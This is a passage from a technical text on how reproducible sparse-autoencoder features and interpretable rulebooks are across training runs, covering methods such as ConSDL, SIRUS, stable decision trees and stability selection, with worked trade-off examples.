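| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The penalty version had almost no unstable features, but it left 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for TopK at a similar sparsity level. JumpReLU had a third as many unstable features as TopK and reconstructed equally well, but it used 93 active features per token where TopK used 80. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features in the main TopK version, but the share levelled off at about 8%.

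Unstable features mostly respond to spelling and punctuation, such as words that begin with "Tor", while stable ones more often respond to phrases and grammatical roles, such as "so as to". Unstable features also matter less to the language model. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Switching off the unstable ones still harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction far less.

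The unstable features are still partly consistent across runs. Their vectors lie mostly in a region with fewer dimensions, called a *subspace*, which is nearly the same in each run even though the individual features within it differ. The main directions of one run's unstable features also describe the unstable features of other runs well.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose one dictionary has three unit vectors in the plane, at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another has three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either dictionary can reconstruct any point in the plane from at most two active features. But no vector in one has a similarity above 0.5 with any vector in the other, so by the usual cut-off the dictionaries share no features. For an activation pointing at 60°, the first dictionary uses two features and the second uses a different one.

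Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of 100 true features, 80 had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Nearly all runs recovered the 80, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a crowded region is enough to cause instability, though they acknowledge that some unstable features in language models may have other causes.

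They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Far fewer features were stable across seeds, but automatic explanations of the features could still score highly. Comparing features across seeds therefore detects a failure that explanation scores can miss.

### Making dictionaries agree

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should prioritize consistency between runs and measure it routinely. Their measure averages the similarity of matched features over pairs of dictionaries, and they report 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on language-model activations. Features that matched well tended to have explanations with similar meanings.

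This 0.80 is the average similarity that well-chosen settings reached, not an improvement over another method. It is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, which is the share of features above a cut-off. If 80% of features had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest had 0.20, the average would be 0.80, even though a fifth of the dictionary had no real counterpart. In the comparison on GPT-2, choosing a more consistent type lowered explained variance by six percentage points for the penalty version and hardly at all for JumpReLU.

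*Archetypal SAE* (2025) requires each dictionary vector to be a weighted average, with positive weights, of activations that the network produced. In an ordinary dictionary, a vector can point anywhere. The method is aimed at image models, where small changes in the dataset had altered ordinary dictionaries considerably. Older methods of dictionary learning were more stable but reconstructed the data less well, and the restriction is meant to combine their stability with the better reconstruction of ordinary dictionaries. The method may not carry over to text, since Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction when they tried it on language-model activations.

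Their own remedy is to pool the features of dictionaries from many runs, remove near-duplicates, keep the 16,384 that reappear most often, and briefly train the resulting dictionary. Stable features dominated the new dictionary even with a modest number of runs, and its explained variance was close to that of an ordinary one. On standard benchmarks, its explanations scored 0.850, up from 0.818, but scores on two tests of how well features isolate a particular concept fell slightly, from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090.

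Pooling takes extra computing because all the source dictionaries must be trained first. Some features also became less reproducible during the final training, which suggests that unstable directions help reconstruction. The stability figures measure how often a pooled feature appears in ordinary runs. A more direct test would be to build two pooled dictionaries from separate sets of runs and compare them.

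Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, blame the encoder. It has to estimate all the activations in one step, and they found that solving for the best activations separately for each input gave better answers even with the dictionary unchanged. Their method, ConSDL, therefore has no encoder. For each input, it

- searches for the few active features that best rebuild the activations under a sparsity penalty
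- recalculates how active those features are without the penalty, which would otherwise make the values too small
- updates the dictionary, with an extra penalty if two features active together point in nearly the same direction.

Choi and colleagues tested it on two vision models and two language models, with three dictionary sizes, three sparsity levels and three seeds for each combination. The average similarity between matched features was 0.84, which is 17.6% higher than the average of six other types of autoencoder. The correlation between the activations of matched features was 0.78, which is 35.9% higher than the average of the other types. But the gains over the best competitor on each measure were only 1.9% and 13.3%. They describe the reconstruction as similar to that of the other types. Training takes more computation, and they have not tested models with billions of parameters.

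The experiments also show that near-duplicate features can make the consistency score misleadingly high. Without the extra penalty in the last step, the largest dictionary for one vision model contained 5,564 near-duplicates among its 12,288 features, and the similarity between seeds was 0.85. With the penalty, there was one duplicate and the similarity was 0.78. Duplicates give each feature more chances to be matched, so a consistency score means little without a count of duplicates.

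A method can be consistent between seeds and still change considerably with dictionary size. In a vision model, a ConSDL feature for golden retrievers in a small dictionary corresponded to six features in a dictionary four times as large, representing details such as fur, tails and muzzles. Penalty and TopK autoencoders kept almost the same retriever feature, with similarities of 0.99 and 0.98. The number of active features also rose from about 32 to 128, so the change isn't due to dictionary size alone. But Choi and colleagues found more of this splitting with ConSDL than with the other two types in all four models. They regard the splitting as an advantage because the larger dictionary reveals finer concepts, though someone who has learned the old features would have a new set to learn.

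### Whether a stable region is enough for a reader

A stable subspace is enough for some purposes. In the earlier example, both sets of three vectors span the same plane, so a researcher can use either set to remove everything the network represents in that plane, or to check whether the network stores any information there. But the choice of dictionary matters when the researcher wants to remove a single feature, because no feature in the other dictionary would have the same effect.

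Even separate language models can have feature spaces of similar shape. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired features from different models that were active on the same tokens. The relations among features in one model resembled those among their partners in the other more closely than they would under random pairing. But they first discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or shared no keyword among their top tokens, so high similarity among the remaining pairs doesn't mean the two full sets of features agree.

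A stable subspace is not enough for people who read explanations, because they usually see a list of individual named features. In the plane example, the two dictionaries give different lists for the same activation, and someone reading one list could not tell that the other describes the same activation.

How much this matters depends on how the reader uses the list. In the main experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues, stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Given the number of features in each group, an average token has 64 active features, of which about 38 are stable, 3 are unstable, and the rest are intermediate in stability. Those three will seldom mislead a reader who wants the gist of what the network represents.

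Listing every feature of a model is a more demanding use of a dictionary. Paulo and Belrose describe the hope that researchers could do this and then verify, for example, that the model will never lie. If a third of the features in one dictionary are missing from eight others, failing to find a deception feature is weak evidence that the model has none.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this field, recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss, and presenting the features as one valid approximate decomposition instead of the true one. It also recommends switching features off or on to see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. This test can confirm that a feature has the effect its name suggests, but another run might still not find that feature.

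A developer could also print each feature's reappearance rate next to its name and show unstable features from the same region as a group. The rates would apply only to the dictionary size and sparsity level at which the developer measured them. For example, the golden retriever feature could reappear with every seed in the small dictionary and still be replaced by six others in the larger one.

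## How accuracy and stability are traded

Some types of sparse autoencoder learned more repeatable features but reconstructed the activations less well. Choosing between rulebooks can involve a similar trade-off. Suppose the lender has trained many models and measured the accuracy and stability of each. A model is *Pareto optimal* if no other is at least as good on both measures and better on one. These models form a *frontier*. The lender can improve on any model off the frontier in one measure without doing worse in the other, but moving along the frontier means giving up some accuracy or stability.

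In the work below, stability nearly always means that models trained with the same hyperparameter setting on different data samples have similar rules or variables. Researchers then look for a setting that does well on this measure.

### How SIRUS builds a rulebook

Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019), in *SIRUS*, start from a random forest, which is usually accurate but far too large to read. Instead of combining the trees' predictions, their algorithm looks for rules that many of the trees share. To predict a yes/no outcome, it

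- divides the values of each numerical variable into ten groups of equal size and lets trees split only at the boundaries
- grows thousands of trees with at most two splits on any path, each on a random sample of the cases and with a random choice of variables at each split
- turns every node below the root into a rule and counts the share of trees that contain it
- keeps the rules whose share is above a threshold p₀
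- removes any rule whose output follows from the outputs of more frequent rules
- averages the outputs of the remaining rules.

Without the fixed boundaries, one tree might split at an income of 30,000 and another at 30,500. Each version of the rule would then appear in only a few trees, and both might fall below the threshold.

Every rule gives one output to cases that meet its condition and another to all other cases, so the two branches below a tree's root produce the same rule. This is one reason for removing redundant rules. A tree with two levels of splits has six rules, but only three are needed.

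SIRUS learned seven rules from the records of 887 *Titanic* passengers. One rule gives a survival rate of 19% for men and 74% for women, and another gives 95% for women in first or second class and 25% for everyone else. For a woman in first class who paid more than £10.50 and travelled without parents or children, the seven rules give 74%, 56%, 95%, 50%, 35%, 64% and 72%, and the model predicts their average, 64%.

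Anyone can check the average by hand, but it is far below the 95% from the rule that describes her most closely. The error measure used by Bénard and colleagues doesn't penalise this because it depends only on the order of the predictions. It is 1 − AUC, where AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor. The seven rules have an error of 0.17, compared with 0.13 for a random forest.

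Limiting paths to two splits also favours stability. With 100 variables there are about a thousand possible rules with one condition, a million with two and ten billion with three, so a given three-condition rule seldom recurs across trees. Allowing a third split clearly improved accuracy on only one of 19 datasets. Still, SIRUS at its default depth could not learn any of the four rules in the lender's model, because each has three conditions.

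### What the threshold changes

In a later version for numerical outcomes, Bénard and colleagues replaced the plain average with nonnegative weights from a ridge regression. They applied it to daily ozone levels in Los Angeles and grew about 9,000 trees. The most frequent rule, which tests whether the temperature is below 65°F, appeared in 29% of the trees, and the next appeared in 17%. The four after that appeared in 6.3, 6.1, 6.0 and 5.8%.

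A threshold of 10% keeps two rules, and a slightly different sample would probably give the same two. A threshold of 6.05% separates the fourth rule from the fifth, although their frequencies differ by only 0.1 percentage points. With 9,000 trees, a frequency of 6% has a standard error of 0.25 percentage points from the randomness in growing the trees alone, so even changing the seed could swap these two rules.

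Lowering the frequency threshold adds rules, which usually improves accuracy at first. At lower thresholds, however, many rules have nearly the same frequency, so stability tends to fall. Stability also depends on whether the threshold lies in a gap between rule frequencies.

SIRUS limits the effect of the random seed by growing trees until two runs on the same data would share 95% of their rules on average. This takes about ten times as many trees as a forest needs for accuracy. RuleFit and Node harvest, which also extract rules from many trees, produced quite different rule lists when run twice on the same factory data.

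Unlike most hyperparameters, the threshold can be changed without replacing any rules. For a given forest, every rule on the list at a high threshold is also on the list at a lower one. Removing redundant rules doesn't change this, because whether a rule is redundant depends only on more frequent rules. A credit officer who has reviewed ten rules would therefore still find all ten after the lender lowers the threshold. The Concept-based Memory Reasoner can't guarantee this. In the version with weights, however, adding a rule changes the other rules' weights and could reduce one to zero.

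Other settings of SIRUS do not offer this protection. Dividing incomes into eleven groups instead of ten moves every boundary, so rules about income would no longer match exactly, even if most boundaries moved only slightly.

### How its authors choose the threshold

For yes/no outcomes, Bénard and colleagues try thresholds that leave between one and 25 rules, since they consider longer lists unreadable. They estimate each model's error by repeated cross-validation, treat all models within two standard deviations of the lowest error as equally accurate, and choose the one with the fewest rules among them. They don't consider stability directly in this choice, although a shorter list is often more stable.

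For numerical outcomes, they measure error as unexplained variance, the share of the outcome's variation that the predictions miss. They choose the threshold with the smallest value of

√( u² + (0.9 − s)² )

where u is the unexplained variance and s the stability. This is the distance from an ideal model with no unexplained variance and a stability of 0.9, which they set as the target because they rarely saw higher values.

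The paper describes the two aims as equally weighted, but an improvement counts for more on the measure that is further from its ideal. On a dataset of diabetes patients, the chosen model has unexplained variance u = 0.56 and stability s = 0.69, which are 0.56 and 0.21 from their ideals. Reducing unexplained variance by one point would therefore help about 2.7 times as much as raising stability by one point. Yet even a random forest leaves 0.55 of the variance unexplained on these data, so accuracy has little room to improve. On noisy data, the formula gives more weight to the measure that is harder to improve.

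### SIRUS against other rule learners

The table compares SIRUS with RuleFit, Node harvest and CART, a standard decision-tree learner, on two of the 19 datasets with yes/no outcomes. Stability is the average Dice-Sørensen index between models from different folds of a ten-fold cross-validation.

| Dataset | Learner | Rules | Stability | Error (1 − AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | CART | 18 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
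| | RuleFit | 33 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| | Node harvest | 33 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| | SIRUS | 20 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Heart Statlog | CART | 10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| | RuleFit | 22 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| | Node harvest | 35 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| | SIRUS | 16 | 0.83 | 0.10 |

On German credit, the chosen threshold gives 22 rules with a stability of 0.66. The table lists 20 rules because it reports an average over the folds. On Heart Statlog, SIRUS is as accurate as a random forest, and two of its models typically share about 13 of their 16 rules.

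SIRUS is more stable and more accurate than CART on both datasets, so choosing it over CART involves no trade-off. On German credit, RuleFit's error is 0.02 lower than that of SIRUS, but about three quarters of RuleFit's rules change from one fold to another. Bénard and colleagues attribute this instability to the lasso, which RuleFit uses to choose among rules that are strongly correlated because they come from the same trees.

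Across the 19 datasets, SIRUS ranked first for stability and tied with Node harvest for second in accuracy, behind RuleFit. However, Bayesian Rule Lists, which builds a rule list from combinations of conditions that occur often in the data, was both more stable and more accurate than SIRUS on three datasets. On one of them, Wilt, it produced ten rules with a stability of 0.94 and an error of 0.07, while SIRUS produced 24 rules with a stability of 0.73 and an error of 0.11.

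Any two of the ten training sets share eight ninths of their cases, so independent samples would probably give lower stability figures. Also, for most competitors, Bénard and colleagues measured stability on models trained with binned data but accuracy on models trained with the original values, so the stability and accuracy in a row for CART come from two different trees.

Stability scores from different studies are also hard to compare. On the ozone data, Bénard and colleagues report a stability of 0.62 for SIRUS, while Margot and Luta report 0.99. Margot and Luta trained their models on separate halves of the data, which should have lowered the score, so the difference must come from how the two studies set up SIRUS or how they match rules.

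### With enough data, the same rules

Bénard and colleagues prove that SIRUS becomes perfectly stable as the amount of data grows. The probability that two independent samples give the same list of rules tends to one. The proof shows that each rule's frequency in the forest settles at a value that depends only on the population. Once the estimates are close enough to these values, every rule stays on the same side of the threshold. The result holds if

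- the number of trees grows without limit
- each tree uses a sample that keeps growing but becomes a vanishing share of the data
- the input variables are continuous and can occur in any combination
- the threshold is not exactly equal to any rule's long-run frequency.

The version for numerical outcomes also needs the outcome to be bounded and the ridge penalty to be above zero.

The lender's data do not meet the third condition, because income and savings always coincide. SIRUS would keep only one of two matching rules about them, and adding more applicants to the data would not determine which one it keeps.

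The theorem doesn't give the sample size needed. In the ozone example, if the frequencies of the fourth and fifth rules really differ by a tenth of a percentage point, separating them with a threshold would take a very large sample. The theorem also covers only a fixed threshold and doesn't guarantee accuracy.

### Stable decision trees

In *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023) look for a stable tree among many candidates. Their motivating example is a hospital that trains a tree, collects data on more patients and retrains it. Physicians who have learned to use the old tree may not trust a new one that looks very different.

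To compare two trees, they describe each path by the range it allows for every variable and the class it predicts. With numerical variables, the distance between two paths is

d = Σⱼ ( |uⱼ − u′ⱼ| + |lⱼ − l′ⱼ| ) / 2Rⱼ + λ · [the classes differ]

where uⱼ and lⱼ are the upper and lower limits of variable j on one path, u′ⱼ and l′ⱼ are the limits on the other, and Rⱼ is the variable's full range. The square bracket is 1 if the classes differ and 0 otherwise. An algorithm pairs up the paths of the two trees so that the total distance is as small as possible, and adds a cost for each path without a partner. Dividing by 2ᴰ(2D + λ), an upper limit for trees of depth D, turns the total into a percentage.

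Suppose incomes range from 0 to 100,000, and one tree refuses applicants with an income below 30,000 while another refuses those below 30,500. Each of the two pairs of paths has a distance of 500/200,000 = 0.0025, for a total of 0.005. With D = 1 and λ = 2, the upper limit is 8, so the trees are about 0.06% of the limit apart.

If the second tree instead tests the amount of savings, the distance is 12.5% of the upper limit wherever the two thresholds lie, even though the tree's only variable has been replaced. Bertsimas and Digalakis acknowledge that this limit is conservative, so small percentages can still reflect substantial changes.

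Their procedure trains a first collection of trees on part of the training data and a second on all of it. Within each collection, the trees differ in the random sample of patients, the maximum depth (3 to 12) and the minimum leaf size (3 to 50). For each tree in the second collection, they measure its average distance from the trees in the first and its AUC on held-out patients. They then keep the Pareto optimal trees. Someone who accepts a small loss of AUC can choose the tree closest to the first collection.

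The stable procedure was tested on six medical datasets. In one example with sarcoma patients, the trees chosen by cross-validation before and after the data doubled were 11.21% apart, with depths of 4 and 2. The trees from the stable procedure were 0.18% apart. They used the same variables, and one threshold shifted slightly.

| Average over six datasets | Most accurate tree | Most stable tree |
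|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.763 |
| Distance from earlier trees | 4.06% | 2.51% |
| Nodes | 55.9 | 43.5 |
| Different variables in the top three, over ten splits | 7.7 | 7.3 |

The most stable tree was 38% closer to the earlier trees, and its AUC was about 0.04 lower. The trade-off was clear on four of the datasets and weak on the other two, where the most accurate trees were also among the most stable. The frontier had five trees on average, few enough for a physician to look at them all.

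The last row is less favourable. For each of ten random splits of the data, Bertsimas and Digalakis listed the chosen tree's three most important variables. The number of different variables fell only from 7.7 to 7.3, although the same few should have kept appearing if the stable procedure had settled on one explanation. Being close to many earlier trees doesn't guarantee that the procedure would choose a similar tree next time.

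The loss of accuracy may also be overstated. If the study used the same held-out patients to pick the most accurate tree and to score it, that tree's AUC is probably too high, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to exceed the true value. On three of the six datasets, the most stable tree had a higher average AUC than an ordinary tree chosen by cross-validation.

The candidates differ in depth and leaf size as well as in their training samples, so this is one of the few experiments in which hyperparameters contribute to the measured instability. But the average distance combines the effects of hyperparameters and samples. Training every combination of settings on the same samples would separate them.

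Some newer methods make stability part of training. MOSS (Liu and Mazumder, 2025) optimizes small rule sets for both accuracy and stability, and computes the frontier between the two so that users can choose a trade-off. For learned concepts, pooled dictionaries and ConSDL, two 2026 methods described earlier, make features more repeatable, and their main drawback is extra computation.

### Choosing a penalty by stability

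Choosing a penalty by prediction error can leave too many variables in a model, as in Yu's brain-imaging study. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, demonstrate this on 115 samples of a bacterium, using the activity of 4,088 genes to predict vitamin B2 production. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so that the shuffled genes carried no information. The lasso, with its penalty set by cross-validation, still kept 14 of the shuffled genes.

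Their method, *stability selection*, avoids settling on one penalty. It repeatedly draws half of the cases at random, fits the lasso at every penalty in a chosen range, and keeps variable k if

max over λ of Πₖ(λ) ≥ π

where Πₖ(λ) is the share of half-samples in which the lasso selects the variable at penalty λ, and π is a cut-off. In the gene data, the first four genes it chose were all unshuffled. With a variant of the lasso that adds randomness of its own, all six came ahead of every shuffled gene.

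The method also limits the expected number of variables selected by mistake, V:

E(V) ≤ q² / ( (2π − 1) p )

Here p is the number of variables and q is the average number that the lasso selects from a half-sample at one or more of the penalties. With 4,088 genes and at most one mistake allowed on average, q can be as high as 57 at a cut-off of 0.9 and 28 at a cut-off of 0.6. The bound assumes that the lasso does no worse than random guessing and that all irrelevant variables are equally likely to be selected, which easily fails when variables are correlated. Shah and Samworth later drew the half-samples in pairs with no cases in common and proved stronger guarantees for a single penalty, according to *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022).

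Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that the results depend little on the cut-off or the range of penalties, as long as both are sensible. A variable qualifies if it is selected often enough at even one penalty. The method therefore makes the choice of penalty less important, but does not test whether a variable is still selected when the penalty changes.

Variables that can replace each other cause a further problem. Suppose the lasso selects income in half of the lender's samples and savings in the other half. Neither reaches a cut-off of 0.6, so the lender would wrongly conclude that neither matters. As a remedy, Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention counting how often the lasso selects at least one variable from a related group, which in this example happens in every sample.

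Liu, Roeder and Wasserman (2010), in *Stability Approach to Regularization Selection (StARS) for High Dimensional Graphical Models*, use stability to choose a single penalty. Their models are graphs in which an edge joins two variables, such as the activity of two genes, if they remain related once all the others are known. They start with a penalty so strong that the graph has no edges, then weaken it step by step. At each step they fit graphs to many random subsamples. If an edge appears in a share θ of them, its instability is

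2θ(1 − θ)

which is how often two of the graphs disagree about it. StARS takes the weakest penalty at which the average instability over all possible edges has not yet gone above 0.05.

Starting from the empty graph matters because very dense graphs are also stable. When nearly every pair of variables has an edge, the graphs estimated from different subsamples agree again. Liu and colleagues call this agreement an artifact, so they ignore any later fall in instability.

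The average can be low even when the subsamples disagree about many edges. A graph of 100 variables has 4,950 possible edges. If 495 of them appear in half of the subsamples and the rest appear always or never, the average is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the graph passes. Müller, Bonneau and Kurtz (2016), in *Generalized Stability Approach for Regularized Graphical Models*, made the procedure much faster and extended it to small groups of connected edges. They recovered the true graph better when they also required these groups to be stable.

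Liu and colleagues designed StARS to include a few false edges rather than miss a true one, because biologists can test a suspected link between two genes but are unlikely to rediscover one that the analysis left out. Meinshausen and Bühlmann designed stability selection to limit false selections, so a lender that must justify each variable to a regulator has more reason to use it.

*Consistent selection of tuning parameters via variable selection stability* (Sun, Wang and Fang, 2012) proposes choosing the penalty at which the selected variables agree most between samples. It measures agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance, as the measure of Nogueira and colleagues does. The criterion can tune any method that selects variables, including stability selection.

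### A worked choice of rulebook size

Suppose the lender trains models with 5, 10 and 20 rules. It measures accuracy by cross-validation and stability as the average Dice-Sørensen index between folds. The standard error of each accuracy estimate is 0.006.

| Rules | Accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.842 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.851 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.853 | 0.52 |

The lender chooses the most stable model size whose accuracy is within one standard error of the best. The best accuracy is 0.853, so a model needs at least 0.847. The ten-rule model meets this threshold, but the five-rule model does not. The lender chooses ten rules because that model is also more stable than the twenty-rule model. This choice adds two mistakes per 1,000 applicants and raises stability by 0.22.

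Other reasonable procedures lead to different choices. Accuracy alone favours 20 rules. A margin of two standard errors lowers the requirement to 0.841, so five rules qualify and are chosen. The distance that Bénard and colleagues use, with the error rate in place of unexplained variance, also favours five rules, where it is smallest. It is 0.18 for five rules, 0.22 for ten and 0.41 for 20. The lender should therefore fix the procedure before seeing the results, as with the choice of a stability measure.

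The difference in accuracy between two models is less uncertain than either accuracy alone, because all three models face the same applicants in each fold and an unusually difficult fold lowers all three accuracies together. If the difference of 0.011 between 5 and 20 rules has a standard error of 0.004, it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the case against five rules is stronger than it appears from the table.

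The stability of 0.74 applies only when the lender allows ten rules. Before settling on that limit, the lender should also compare it with limits of nine and eleven on the same folds, to check that the rules hardly change.

### When stability costs accuracy

Bénard and colleagues also ran SIRUS with about 50 rules, well above their usual limit of 25. Stability fell to around 0.5, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for most tuned models. The table shows how the extra rules affected accuracy.

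| Dataset | Rules when tuned | Stability when tuned | Unexplained variance when tuned | Unexplained variance with about 50 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 6 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Ozone | 11 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Machine | 9 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Diabetes | 12 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

For house prices, a list of 50 rules predicts better than a list of six because it can describe patterns that six rules miss, but the longer list is less repeatable. For diabetes there is almost no trade-off, because twelve rules already predict about as well as a random forest.

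Stability also required little loss of accuracy on the factory data. The dataset has 590 measurements for each of 1,567 semiconductor products, 104 of which failed a test. With only six rules, SIRUS had an error of 0.30, against 0.29 for a random forest, and the stability of its rules was 0.72. CART had an error of 0.48, hardly better than guessing. Node harvest needed 36 rules for an error of 0.32, and limiting it to six raised the error to 0.39. The way the algorithm chose its rules therefore mattered as well as their number.

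Margot and Luta found almost no correlation between accuracy and stability (−0.1 for numerical outcomes and 0.09 for classes). But they pooled different algorithms and datasets, so there could still be a strong trade-off within each algorithm as its settings change.

Binning can also reduce accuracy. Restricting a random forest to ten groups per variable made little difference on most datasets, but on Machine, which records the performance of 209 computers, unexplained variance rose from 0.13 to 0.24. Coarser groups reduce accuracy further. On Spambase, a dataset with a yes/no outcome, the forest's error was 0.02 with ten groups and 0.14 with two. With two groups, each variable can be split in only one place, so rules match more easily, partly because the model can no longer express the differences between them.

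A learner can also gain stability by ignoring most of the information in the data. The extreme case is a rule that never changes. On the Liver Disorders dataset, a learner called CBA produced only two rules and had a stability of 0.91, far above the 0.58 of SIRUS. But its error in predicting who had the disorder was 0.48, close to the 0.5 of random guessing, compared with 0.35 for SIRUS and 0.23 for a random forest.

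Low complexity doesn't explain every high stability score. In Margot and Luta's classification experiments, nearly all models had a stability of 1.0 and many were inaccurate. The paper attributes this to the models being too simple. But on a dataset of white wines, the rule learner PART scored 1.0 even though its rules were about a hundred times as long in total as those of the simplest model, and it was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common class. A perfect score for such a long and inaccurate set of rules is a reason to check how the study matched the rules.

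A rulebook can gain stability by leaving things out, and comparing it with an accurate black box, such as a random forest, helps to detect this. If the two are about equally accurate, as on Heart Statlog, the rulebook has lost little accuracy by being short. If the black box is clearly better, the lender can allow more rules and see whether accuracy improves. With SIRUS for yes/no outcomes, the existing rules stay in place when more are allowed, so a reviewer needs to read only the new ones.
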